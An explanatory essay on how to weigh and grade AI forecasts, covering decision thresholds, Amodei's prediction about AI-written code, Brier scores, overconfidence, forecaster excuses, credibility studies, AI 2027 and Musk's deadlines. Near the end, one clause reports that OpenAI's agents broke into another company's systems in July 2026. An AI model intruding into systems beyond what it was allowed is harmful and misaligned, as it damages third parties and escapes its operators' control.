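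Early signs let people act on a forecast before its final date. They work best when they are specific and forecasters choose them in advance, as Redwood Research did. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make governments reconsider any plan based on a late arrival: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. The second will be hard to apply without agreement on how to measure AI's share of research.

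### Should policy use these probabilities at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments shouldn't rely on numbers like these. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity rest on personal judgement, because there are no past cases like those insurers use for car crashes and no tested theory like the physics astronomers use for asteroid strikes. Nobody has a record of good judgement on such questions either. The 2022 tournament supports this last point, because forecasters' accuracy on its short-range questions was unrelated to their views of long-range risk.

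Their argument is weaker against forecasts of AGI dates, which can eventually be checked and are supported by some measured trends. But it still largely applies, because governments will have to decide before many of those dates arrive.

The usual reply is that a decision implies a forecast whether or not anyone writes one down. Suppose a country can spend $1 billion on preparations that would save it $20 billion if AGI arrived by 2030. If saving money is all that matters, preparing is worthwhile when

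p × $20 billion > $1 billion,

so the probability p has to be above 5%. A government that does nothing is acting as if p were lower than that. Refusing to state a number doesn't avoid the judgement, and it makes the judgement harder for anyone to criticise.

The calculation also shows that unreliable probabilities do the most harm when the threshold lies between competing forecasts. On the tournament's question about Bostrom and AGI by 2030, preparing would be worthwhile at the experts' 9% but not at the superforecasters' 1%. Here Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the decision depends on a number nobody can defend very well. If the preparations would save $200 billion, the threshold falls to 0.5% and both groups would prepare. If they would save only $5 billion, it rises to 20% and neither would. A rough probability is good enough in the last two cases, so it makes sense to work out the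 threshold before arguing about the forecast.

Sarma and colleagues would rather treat AGI forecasts the way military planners treat a possible war, preparing for any plausible and serious case without first agreeing on its probability. That helps when preparation is cheap, but a government can't prepare for everything and has to rank the cases. Sempere also warns that scenario planning could be worse than forecasting, because it may assume even more about how events will unfold and offer no way to notice that every scenario is wrong.

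Some choices don't depend much on the date. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. For example, a government could now start training staff to test AI systems, because it would need those staff in either case. It would have more reason to wait for more evidence before paying to retrain millions of office workers, which would be very expensive if AGI came in 2050.

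## Judging a forecast once its date has passed

Grading a forecast takes five steps:

1. Find the forecaster's exact words and the date they said them.
2. Work out what the words covered, and list every reasonable reading.
3. Find out what had happened by the deadline.
4. Score the forecast against a baseline.
5. Decide what the result says about the forecaster.

Judging the forecaster comes last because anyone who starts with an opinion of the forecaster will be tempted to read the forecast in a way that supports it. When a question has written resolution criteria, the first three steps take minutes. They can take much longer for a remark in an interview, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 prediction about how much code AI would write.

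### Amodei's prediction about code

In the second week of March 2025, Amodei said he thought it would take three to six months to reach a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, transcript). The 90 percent forecast was therefore due to come true between mid-June and mid-September 2025.

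The wording began to change within days. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported the claim as 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption in the article dropped the "may" from the twelve-month prediction. Amodei told the audience that people would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it, and that their productivity would rise for a while. He didn't predict that programmers would soon be out of work, so the survival of programming jobs in 2025 shouldn't be counted as a miss.

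However, he didn't specify whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs across the economy, so "the code" most naturally means everyone's. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written by the AI safety group Redwood Research about seven months after the prediction, charitably treats it as a claim about Anthropic alone.

He also didn't specify how to count code. One option is to count only merged code, meaning code that a company has accepted into the shared collection its staff build on. Another is to count everything useful, even a short script that someone runs once and deletes. The second method favours AI, because AI produces throwaway scripts very easily.

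### What Amodei said later, and what the figures show

Redwood Research collected Amodei's later statements. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

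Redwood Research disagreed that the prediction had come true. It estimated from public statements and private conversations with staff that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged code overall, and around 90% on only a minority of teams. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one-off scripts were also counted.

Amodei repeated his claim in early 2026, saying in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the prediction had "happened at Anthropic". He described it as a prediction about lines of code, which he hadn't specified originally. He also called it "a very weak criterion", because a model can write 90% of the lines without doing 90% of an engineer's work. That is a good point about what the prediction meant, but it doesn't help decide whether it came true on time.

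Better figures came out later. Pichai (2026) gave Google's in *Cloud Next '26*, and Nolan (2026) collected several others in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*. Anthropic published its own in *When AI builds itself* and again in the documents for its stock-market listing, which Business Standard covered in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

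| Date | Whose code | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google's new code | over 25% | Fore |
| April 2025 | Microsoft's | about 30% | Nolan |
| Autumn 2025 | Google's new code | 50% | Pichai |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's merged code | about 50% | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's, company-wide | 70% to 90% | Nolan |
| January 2026 (study published) | Python functions on GitHub, United States | about 29% | Nolan |
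| April 2026 | Google's new code | 75% | Pichai |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's merged code | over 80% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Contributions to Anthropic's code | over 90% | Business Standard |

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell AI, and outsiders can't check them. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) makes this point about Pichai's claims. The figures also measure different things. Anthropic explains that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while its figure for May counts only merged lines and misses some that Claude wrote. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the listing documents don't define a "contribution", so the rise from over 80% to over 90% may partly reflect a different way of counting.

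The prediction was clearly wrong about everyone's code, since even Google had reached only 50% that autumn. It was probably wrong about Anthropic's merged code too. If it covered every useful script at Anthropic, it may have been roughly right.

The forecast looked only six months ahead, but people were still disputing the result a year later because of the missing definition. Anthropic could have checked a more precise version in an afternoon, such as "In the 30 days before September 10, 2025, Claude will write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's main codebase, according to a figure the company publishes."

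Other short-range forecasts have the same problem. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, according to the blogger jessicata, who collects predictions about AI each year. By May, the best task horizon was above eight hours at 50% success but well below that at 80%, so whether he was right depends on the success rate, which he didn't specify.

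### Scoring the prediction

Amodei gave no probability, so Redwood Research inferred one. It assumed that his median was in the middle of his range, at about four and a half months, and that he was about 65% confident of reaching 90% within six months. If the prediction failed, a 65% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

Whether Amodei's 90% forecast was closer than a baseline of "no change" depends on whose code is counted. At Google, "no change" would have been about 25 percentage points too low that autumn and Amodei's forecast was 40 too high, so the baseline was closer. Anthropic says that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before February 2025. If Redwood Research's 50% figure is right, "no change" would have been more than 45 points too low at Anthropic, and Amodei's forecast was slightly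 closer, at 40 points too high. Narrowly beating "no change" isn't impressive when a quantity grows this fast.

Redwood Research also estimated that it would have gained a little over one bit of credit from Amodei. A forecaster gains one bit by giving twice as much probability as the other forecaster to what happened. If Amodei gave a 35% chance to missing the deadline, a doubter who gave it 70% would gain one bit. But Redwood Research hadn't published its own probabilities beforehand, so its estimate is partly a guess about what they would have been.

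Redwood Research's next forecast, made in October 2025, was that AI would reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the original prediction. Anthropic's figure of over 80% came 14 months after that prediction, so Redwood Research was probably slightly too early as well, though lines that Anthropic's count missed could make up the difference.

### Wrong timing and wrong direction

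Amodei was much more wrong about the timing than about the direction. Anthropic reported that AI's share of code was above 90% in September 2026, about 18 months after he spoke and three times the longest period he had given. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, made the opposite mistake when he said, in the same week as Amodei's talk, that AI could write 20% to 30% of code, "not 90%". His estimate was closer than Amodei's to Google's figure in autumn 2025, but by April 2026 it was about 50 percentage points below Google's figure, while Amodei's was 15 points above it.

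Which mistake matters more depends on the decision. A manager who stopped hiring programmers for autumn 2025 because of Amodei's forecast would have acted about a year too soon, but a student choosing a four-year degree would have learned more from his forecast than from Krishna's.

It's best to grade direction and timing as separate forecasts. "AI will write much more of the code" was correct, but it was much easier to get right than "90% within six months", so it deserves less credit.

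### What one miss proves

One miss proves very little about a forecaster. Suppose Ana is well calibrated, so her 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, while Ben's come true only half the time. You see the result of one 70% forecast without knowing who made it. The chance of a miss is 30% if the forecaster is Ana and 50% if it is Ben, so a miss is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, times as likely to happen with Ben.

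Many results give much stronger evidence. If the forecasts are independent, the odds multiply. Each pair of one hit and one miss has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under Ben and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 under Ana, so ten hits and ten misses favour Ben by

(0.25/0.21)¹⁰ = 5.7 to 1.

| Result | Chance if Ana | Chance if Ben | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 miss in 1 | 30% | 50% | Ben, 1.7 to 1 |
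| 6 misses in 20 | 19% | 3.7% | Ana, 5.2 to 1 |
| 10 misses in 20 | 3.1% | 18% | Ben, 5.7 to 1 |

Even ten misses in twenty forecasts don't establish whether the forecaster was Ana. If you were 80% sure beforehand that it was, one miss should lower that to 71%, and all twenty results together should lower it to 41%.

A single miss is stronger evidence against a forecaster who was very confident. If Ana's 99% forecasts come true 99% of the time and Ben's come true only half the time, a miss is 50 times as likely from Ben as from Ana. At the 65% that Redwood Research inferred for Amodei, a miss is only 1.4 times as likely from a forecaster who is right half the time as from one who is right 65% of the time. This is a good reason to ask forecasters for probabilities, because without them a miss at 65% looks the same as a miss at 99%.

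Twenty forecasts that all fail because one model came out late aren't independent, and are closer to one miss than to twenty.

### How long a record takes to build

Telling Ana from Ben with odds of 20 to 1 takes about 35 independent forecasts on average. Someone who makes five six-month forecasts every half-year will have 35 results after three and a half years. If the forecasts are for ten years ahead instead, the first results come after ten years and the 35th after thirteen. By then the forecaster may have changed methods or retired, and the people who needed the forecasts will have made their decisions without a track record to go on.

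Records covering a few years form quickly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, with answers due between six months and more than six years later. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. A single person can also build such a record. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, a forecaster who became active on Metaculus in 2020 reviewed their own record of little more than two years.

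People who forecast a decade ahead can also make shorter-term forecasts, but the 2022 tournament suggested that a good record on these is only indirect evidence of how accurate their longer-term forecasts are.

### Finding overconfidence before the answers arrive

One can sometimes show that a group is overconfident without waiting for the outcome. Carlini (2024) argued in *You should forecast the future of AI* that many people with firm opinions about AI's future would have been just as confident five years earlier. He then asked his readers for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, on subjects ranging from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. Most of the questions asked for a range that readers were 90% sure would contain the answer.

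Carlini (2025) reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* that people were overconfident when they forecast AI progress. One question was what percentage of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%" and been certain of being right, but people chose ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them can be right, whatever happens by 2027. If the ranges were as reliable as people claimed, about 90% would be right. He found the same overconfidence across all the questions, among people who expected AGI soon and people who thought AI was a fad.

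If three people give 90% ranges of 10–30%, 40–60% and 70–90%, the answer can fall in at most one of them, so at least two people must be wrong. If the ranges all overlap, the whole group could still be wrong. Comparing ranges also can't show which members of the group are overconfident.

Carlini's respondents were readers of his website, and some may not have thought carefully about what 90% means. But graded forecasts have shown overconfidence too. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 questions for which Metaculus users had given a middle range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. About eight answers should have fallen inside, but only two did. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%. Both of those questions asked how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, which the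 analysis suggests is easier to extrapolate than, for example, how many computers will pass a particular speed test.

Forecasters aren't always overconfident, though. The ranges people gave for benchmark scores in AI Digest's survey were about the right width. Those forecasts were for about a year ahead, while Carlini's were for two to five years ahead, so people may not widen their ranges enough as the date gets further away.

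### Excuses, and when they are fair

When a forecast fails, the forecaster often has an explanation. In his 2005 book on political experts, Philip Tetlock catalogued the defences they used. Experts whose forecasts had failed accepted these defences more readily than those whose forecasts had succeeded. The table adds a test for each defence.

| Defence | When it is fair |
|---|---|
| "The conditions for my forecast weren't met" | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand, and it really did fail |
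| "An outside shock changed everything" | The shock came from outside the subject, and the forecaster had left some probability for surprises |
| "It nearly happened" | Evidence from before the deadline shows that it was close, and the forecaster also admits to successes that nearly failed |
| "Only the timing was off" | The event followed soon after the deadline, compared with the original forecast horizon |
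| "Nobody can predict this subject" | The forecaster said so beforehand and gave a probability close to the baseline |
| "It was the right mistake to make" | The forecaster had said that one kind of error would cost more than the other |
| "Unlikely things sometimes happen" | The forecaster's unlikely outcomes happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply |

The defence that "only the timing was off" is stronger when the delay is short relative to the forecast's original horizon. In late 2024 the forecaster teortaxesTex predicted that a model as good as OpenAI's o3, and small enough to fit in 256 gigabytes of memory, could exist by the third quarter of 2025. jessicata graded this "False, but close", because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in the fourth quarter. The delay was at most three months on a horizon of about nine, or a third of the horizon.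 If Amodei's prediction is read as being about merged code, it came true about a year late on a horizon of six months, so the delay was twice the horizon. There is no natural cutoff, but the defence is reasonable for the first delay and weak for the second.

The timing defence is also weak because, when an event is likely to happen eventually, anyone who predicts it too early can keep saying "not yet" indefinitely. The remedy is to ask the forecaster for a new date and a probability, then grade that forecast too.

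A claim that a forecast nearly came true needs evidence, because people can imagine a near miss for almost anything. Amodei could fairly point to the teams at Anthropic where AI was already writing about 90% of the code. That supports a claim that the company was on its way, but Redwood Research estimated that the company-wide average was still 40 percentage points short of 90%.

Forecasters who overestimated a danger sometimes call it the right mistake, because underestimating the danger would have been worse. This defence can justify an action without justifying the probability. A government might sensibly prepare for an AI system that could help build weapons even if the system had only a 10% chance of appearing that year. If an official had announced a 90% chance to make people take the danger seriously, the preparations could still have been sensible, but the forecast would have been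 bad.

### Lists of famous misses

Collections of failed predictions are a poor way to judge forecasters. If 100 perfectly calibrated people each make ten forecasts with 90% confidence, about 100 of the 1,000 forecasts will fail. Someone could publish the 50 most embarrassing failures, even though every forecaster was perfectly calibrated.

jessicata's list includes eleven graded predictions about 2025. Nine were false or mostly false, one was partly correct, and one was correct. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, who expected no single system to complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks. Most of the failures overestimated AI. jessicata warns that this is partly a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. Only one of the eleven came with a probability, a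 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems.

Many forecasts have been just as wrong in the other direction because they underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A fair record includes every forecast a person made over some period, or a sample chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. jessicata partly does this by collecting new predictions each year and grading them later, though her selection still favours predictions that caught her attention. A reader of the list suggested writing software to gather every prediction made by about 100 influential people and grade them automatically. That would remove most of the selection bias, but the grades would still depend on how the software interpreted phrases such as Amodei's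 "the code".

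## How wrong forecasts affect credibility

Audiences can trust a forecaster much more or much less than the forecaster's record justifies. A single miss should barely lower anyone's opinion of a good forecaster, yet people may bring up a famous one for years. Other forecasters miss one date after another and keep their audience.

### After an unlikely outcome

Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, asked 291 people to imagine an erupting volcano. Some read an expert's forecast that the lava was "unlikely" to flow 3.5 kilometres, some read that there was a "20% likelihood" of this, and the rest read both phrases, in one order or the other. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, then learned that the lava had flowed further than 3.5 kilometres and rated the expert again.

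An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so the outcome didn't show that the expert was wrong, but the expert lost credibility whatever the wording. The loss was largest after "unlikely" and smallest after the number alone. Even "unlikely (20% likelihood)" led to a greater loss than the number alone. The researchers' explanation is that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening. In earlier experiments, when people were asked how far a flood was "unlikely" to reach, they tended to name a distance greater than any in the data they had seen, as if the word meant "impossible".

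Two more experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used forecasts of floods and forest fires. An expert who gave a range of 10–30% lost about as much credibility as one who said 20%, and narrowing the range to 15–25% made no detectable difference. Jenkins and colleagues cite an earlier study of terrorism forecasts in which a range protected the forecaster's credibility better than a single percentage, so the evidence on ranges is mixed. Using words instead of numbers also had no detectable effect on people's stated intentions to evacuate or buy insurance.

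In all these experiments, the forecaster called something unlikely and it happened, whereas a missed AI date usually means the forecaster called something likely and it didn't happen. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested both kinds of error, along with forecasts that came true. In their first experiment, 258 people read a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "likely" or "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 70% chance" or "about a 20% chance" of rising substantially.

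| Forecast | What the stock did | Who had more credibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" or 20% | Rose | The adviser who gave a number |
| "Unlikely" or 20% | Fell | The adviser who said "unlikely" |
| "Likely" or 70% | Rose or fell | No detectable difference |

Giving a number therefore helps the credibility of a sceptic who gives an AI breakthrough a low chance and then sees it happen, but it had no measurable benefit for someone who called an event likely and was wrong. Accuracy mattered much more than wording, with average credibility of 6.97 for accurate forecasts and 3.92 for inaccurate ones. Neither study tested a flat "this will happen", so they can't show how much worse such a prediction would have done.

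### Whether people dislike uncertainty

Forecasters may not need to leave out probabilities to seem credible. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice before forecasting an uncertain event, such as the result of a baseball game. Participants thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure", but they rated "There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" at least as highly as "The Chicago Cubs will win". Given a choice between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes one exception: people disliked a "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

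Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people would use an adviser's numerical forecast instead of their own. In all but one study, people relied more on the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. A forecaster can therefore sound sure of the analysis while giving a wide range.

However, Rude (2023) lists several studies in which overly precise predictions may have made experts more credible, and suggests that the effect may depend on the kind of uncertainty people think they face. People don't expect an adviser to know who will win a baseball game, but they may expect the head of an AI company to know what its models will do next year, and may take a forecast of "30%" as a sign of ignorance.

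These experiments are probably better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size in public life. Participants read one or two short forecasts from a stranger and had little or nothing at stake, whereas public figures have supporters and opponents who made up their minds long ago. A probability also can't protect a forecaster's credibility if the audience never sees it. For example, one report published within days of Amodei's twelve-month prediction about code left out his "may".

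### Why forecasters play safe or exaggerate

Forecasters have reputations to protect, which can affect what they say before anyone knows the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, start from an honest forecast, which combines the forecaster's own estimate with the consensus:

honest forecast = (τ × own estimate + ν × consensus)/(τ + ν).

Here τ and ν are the precisions of the two, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Suppose the consensus date for an AI milestone is 2040, and a forecaster's own equally precise analysis gives 2030. Her honest forecast is 2035, halfway between them.

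Now suppose she also wants people to think she is well informed. Well-informed people's own analyses tend to come closer to the truth, and her best guess at the truth is 2035, so she wants people to believe that her analysis gave 2035. An honest forecaster whose analysis gave 2035 would say 2037.5, halfway between that date and the consensus of 2040. If her audience assumes she is honest, she does best to say 2037.5 too, two and a half years closer to the consensus than she believes.

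An audience that understands this trick will correct for it, so it stops working. In the model, forecasters then give less precise forecasts, such as "before the middle of the century". Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment that rewarded people for seeming well informed. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand, because there was less of a consensus to follow.

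A contest has the opposite effect. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in the 2030s and a 5% chance of arriving next year, and everyone who is right shares a prize. If 99 people have chosen the 2030s, one more person who joins them has a 60% chance of winning a hundredth of the prize, for an expected 0.6%. Someone who is the only person to choose next year can expect 5%. The bold answer pays about eight times as much on average, although it is only a twelfth as likely to be right. Competition for attention works similarly, because people remember the one forecaster who predicted a surprise and forget the others who tried to predict one.

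Honest forecasters give some weight to the consensus, so their forecasts vary less than outcomes do and tend to be too moderate in unusual years. Cautious forecasts therefore aren't proof that forecasters are protecting their reputations. The superforecasters who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament may have given their honest estimates.

Concern for reputation restrains a forecaster only if someone will check the forecast. A forecast for 2050 can attract attention now, but most of the audience will have lost interest before anyone can test it. The date can also change by decades before it arrives, as AI researchers' date for top-level mathematical proofs did between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

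When a forecast names a near date, critics know when to check it. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research wrote that it expected Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 to be "clearly falsified" by mid-2027. It also pointed out that some of Anthropic's wording, such as "we expect", suggests a probability above 50%, though the company hadn't given one. If the prediction fails, readers won't know how confident Anthropic was, so they can't tell how much trust it should lose. Anthropic should still get some credit for making a prediction that could soon be proved wrong, a risk that people who predict AGI for 2050 avoid.

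### The title of AI 2027

*AI 2027* gave probabilities for many dates, but its title named only one year. Co-author Eli Lifland told AXRP that the name had helped focus readers on the timeline more than the team expected. He thought this was partly good, because people began to take fast progress seriously, but some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median.

When the medians moved later, some of the press reported this as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The article was one of several that AI Futures Project said contained substantial errors. The group's website had caused some of the confusion by displaying results based on Lifland's estimates. Journalists attributed these results to the better-known Daniel Kokotajlo, even though they were labelled as Lifland's beside the graphs.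 The site now shows Kokotajlo's by default.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by two years, but according to Lifland he still gave about a 20% chance to AGI by the end of 2027. Some movement of this kind happens automatically as time passes without AGI. The forecaster in the earlier example gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later, so her median is the middle of 2029. If 2026 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, the other probabilities rise in proportion and her median moves half a year later, to the end of 2029.

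The AI Futures Project's defence is that forecasters should change their forecasts as evidence comes in, and it has promised regular updates. In April 2026 the project moved its dates earlier, and by November Kokotajlo again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. This supports the defence, because people who only wanted to back away quietly from a failed prediction would be unlikely to return to it.

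Critics can still reasonably complain that a title naming one year gets attention by sounding certain, and that forecasters who choose such a title can't expect everyone to have read the probabilities. Some of the changes also corrected mistakes. Lifland says outside critics, including Peter Johnson, found problems in the forecasting model. Forecasters should lose a little credibility when they change a date because of a modelling error, but none when they change it because the world has changed.

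### Elon Musk's deadlines

For more than a decade, Elon Musk has predicted that self-driving cars and superhuman AI would arrive soon. The table lists some of his best-known predictions.

| When he said it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Fully self-driving Teslas in about two years | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
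| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Missed; Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Missed on any ordinary reading |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human, possibly by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027 | Open |

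The fifth forecast is somewhat open to dispute because "smarter" has no agreed test. But OpenAI itself estimated that in March 2026 its agents still failed most day-long research tasks without help, so AI was well short of the best humans at some mental work.

This is a list of famous misses, so it can't show how often Musk is right. He has also been on time, as when xAI released Grok 4 within days of the date he had given. The launch dates he gives a few weeks ahead deserve more trust than his dates for solving a hard problem.

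Musk made his robotaxi forecast at most 20 months ahead, and even a tiny service took another four and a half years after that, so "only the timing was off" is a poor defence of it. The defence works better for his AI dates. Between July 2020 and January 2026, his date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2025 to the end of 2026 or 2027, a delay of one and a half to two and a half years. If he had kept saying "five years from now", the date would have moved by five and a half years. This comparison is rough because the 2020 and 2026 forecasts describe slightly different things.

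Musk has clearly kept his audience despite the missed dates. One reason may be that his companies do build cars and rockets, though often late, so people expect something to arrive eventually. New deadlines also get more news coverage than missed ones, because nothing happens on the day a deadline is missed. The AI Futures Project explained a two-year change to its forecast in detail, and people still wrote that it was retreating, so audiences don't reliably reward the more careful forecaster.

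### Warnings that come to nothing

Many people who worry about AI fear that failed warnings will make the public ignore a correct one. This has happened with other dangers. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, the evacuation alarm has gone off by mistake so often that many residents no longer leave. Nautilus reports that the mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds that "nobody's coming up".

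In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution, not a prediction, but it is easy to remember as a false alarm.

The problem could be worse for AI than for dams. A warning that AI will kill everyone can come true only once, so the people who give it can never build up a record of successes. Each predicted date that passes also gives their opponents another failed forecast to quote. Audiences may blame a whole field for one person's mistake. Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going* reports that Sam Altman admitted he may have overestimated how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs, and treats such revisions as the "clearest sign yet" that nobody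 knows where AI is heading. A reader who accepts that could dismiss someone else's warning about AI-designed weapons because Altman revised his forecast about jobs.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested how false alarms affect people's decisions. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 1,000/5,000, or 20%. A computer advised participants, and the researchers varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before it recommended salting.

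With the best threshold, 20%, the computer recommended salt on 45 of 60 nights, and 29 of those were false alarms. Raising the threshold to 40% reduced the false alarms to eight but left the roads unsalted on many nights that froze. Someone who always followed the 20% advice would have finished with $15,000, while someone who always followed the 40% advice would have finished with nothing. Yet participants rated the 40% advice slightly higher for trust.

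Slightly reducing false alarms, by using a threshold of 30%, had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice. Adding the chance of freezing to the advice led people to follow it more often and make better decisions, even after repeated false alarms. In the baseball studies, by contrast, people judged the advice before they knew the result.

Good warnings about AI will mostly be false alarms when precautions are a small burden compared with the possible loss. If forecasters warn about ten separate dangers that each have a 10% chance, they should expect about nine not to happen. A year without the predicted event is also very weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a 10% chance that year. If a sceptic had said 1%, the result favours the sceptic's forecast by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

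That defence weakens when the forecast is repeated. A 10% risk every year means a 65% chance over ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so someone who repeats the warning through a decade without a disaster should begin to lose credibility. The defence also doesn't help people who never gave a number, such as someone who said that AI "will" cause a disaster by 2027 and claims in 2028 to have meant 10%.

Forecasters who expected too little from AI have also been wrong, including the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and the AI researchers surveyed that year. Their misses are less embarrassing because there was no set date when everyone could see the forecasts fail. But if failed warnings make us trust people who warn about AI less, the same standard should apply to people whose reassurances fail. Some warnings have also partly come true, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in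 July 2026.

False alarms don't always make people stop listening. Most people who evacuate unnecessarily before a hurricane leave again the next time, and people seem to tolerate false alarms better when they can tell what caused them. The worry about losing credibility is therefore most justified for unqualified warnings that give a date and no explanation. Waiting until a danger is almost certain would avoid most false alarms, but by then it could be too late to act.

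### Keeping credibility after a miss

Stating a probability in advance has the best evidence. People don't seem to mind it beforehand, it helps when an unlikely event happens, and it made people more willing to follow weather warnings. The number should appear without "unlikely" in front of it, and in the headline or first sentence, because most people who hear about a forecast will never open the appendix.

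Less direct evidence supports the practice of saying beforehand what would change one's mind. The milestones Redwood Research worked out for Anthropic's prediction let readers compare progress with the forecast long before 2027. They also make it harder for a forecaster to invent a reason afterwards for changing a date. It is uncertain whether audiences trust forecasters more for doing this, though the evidence on explained false alarms is encouraging.

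Forecasters who publish grades for their own past predictions, as the State of AI Report does, make their record easier for outsiders to check. Collins and Mandel found that accuracy had a large effect on credibility, so forecasters can gain from showing their successes beside their failures. That finding doesn't prove that people believe self-awarded grades, and forecasters have a reason to grade themselves generously. They can reduce this problem by fixing the grading rules in advance. It also helps to invite others to answer the same questions, as AI Futures Project did in January 2026, because readers can then compare forecasters who faced the same surprises.

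Collins and Mandel also recommend separating forecasts from advice, using numbers for the forecast and reasons for the advice. An official could say that there is a 10% chance that an AI system will help someone build a weapon this year, and that the government should prepare because preparation is cheap and an attack could kill thousands. If the year passes without such a case, the official can still defend both the forecast and the preparations.
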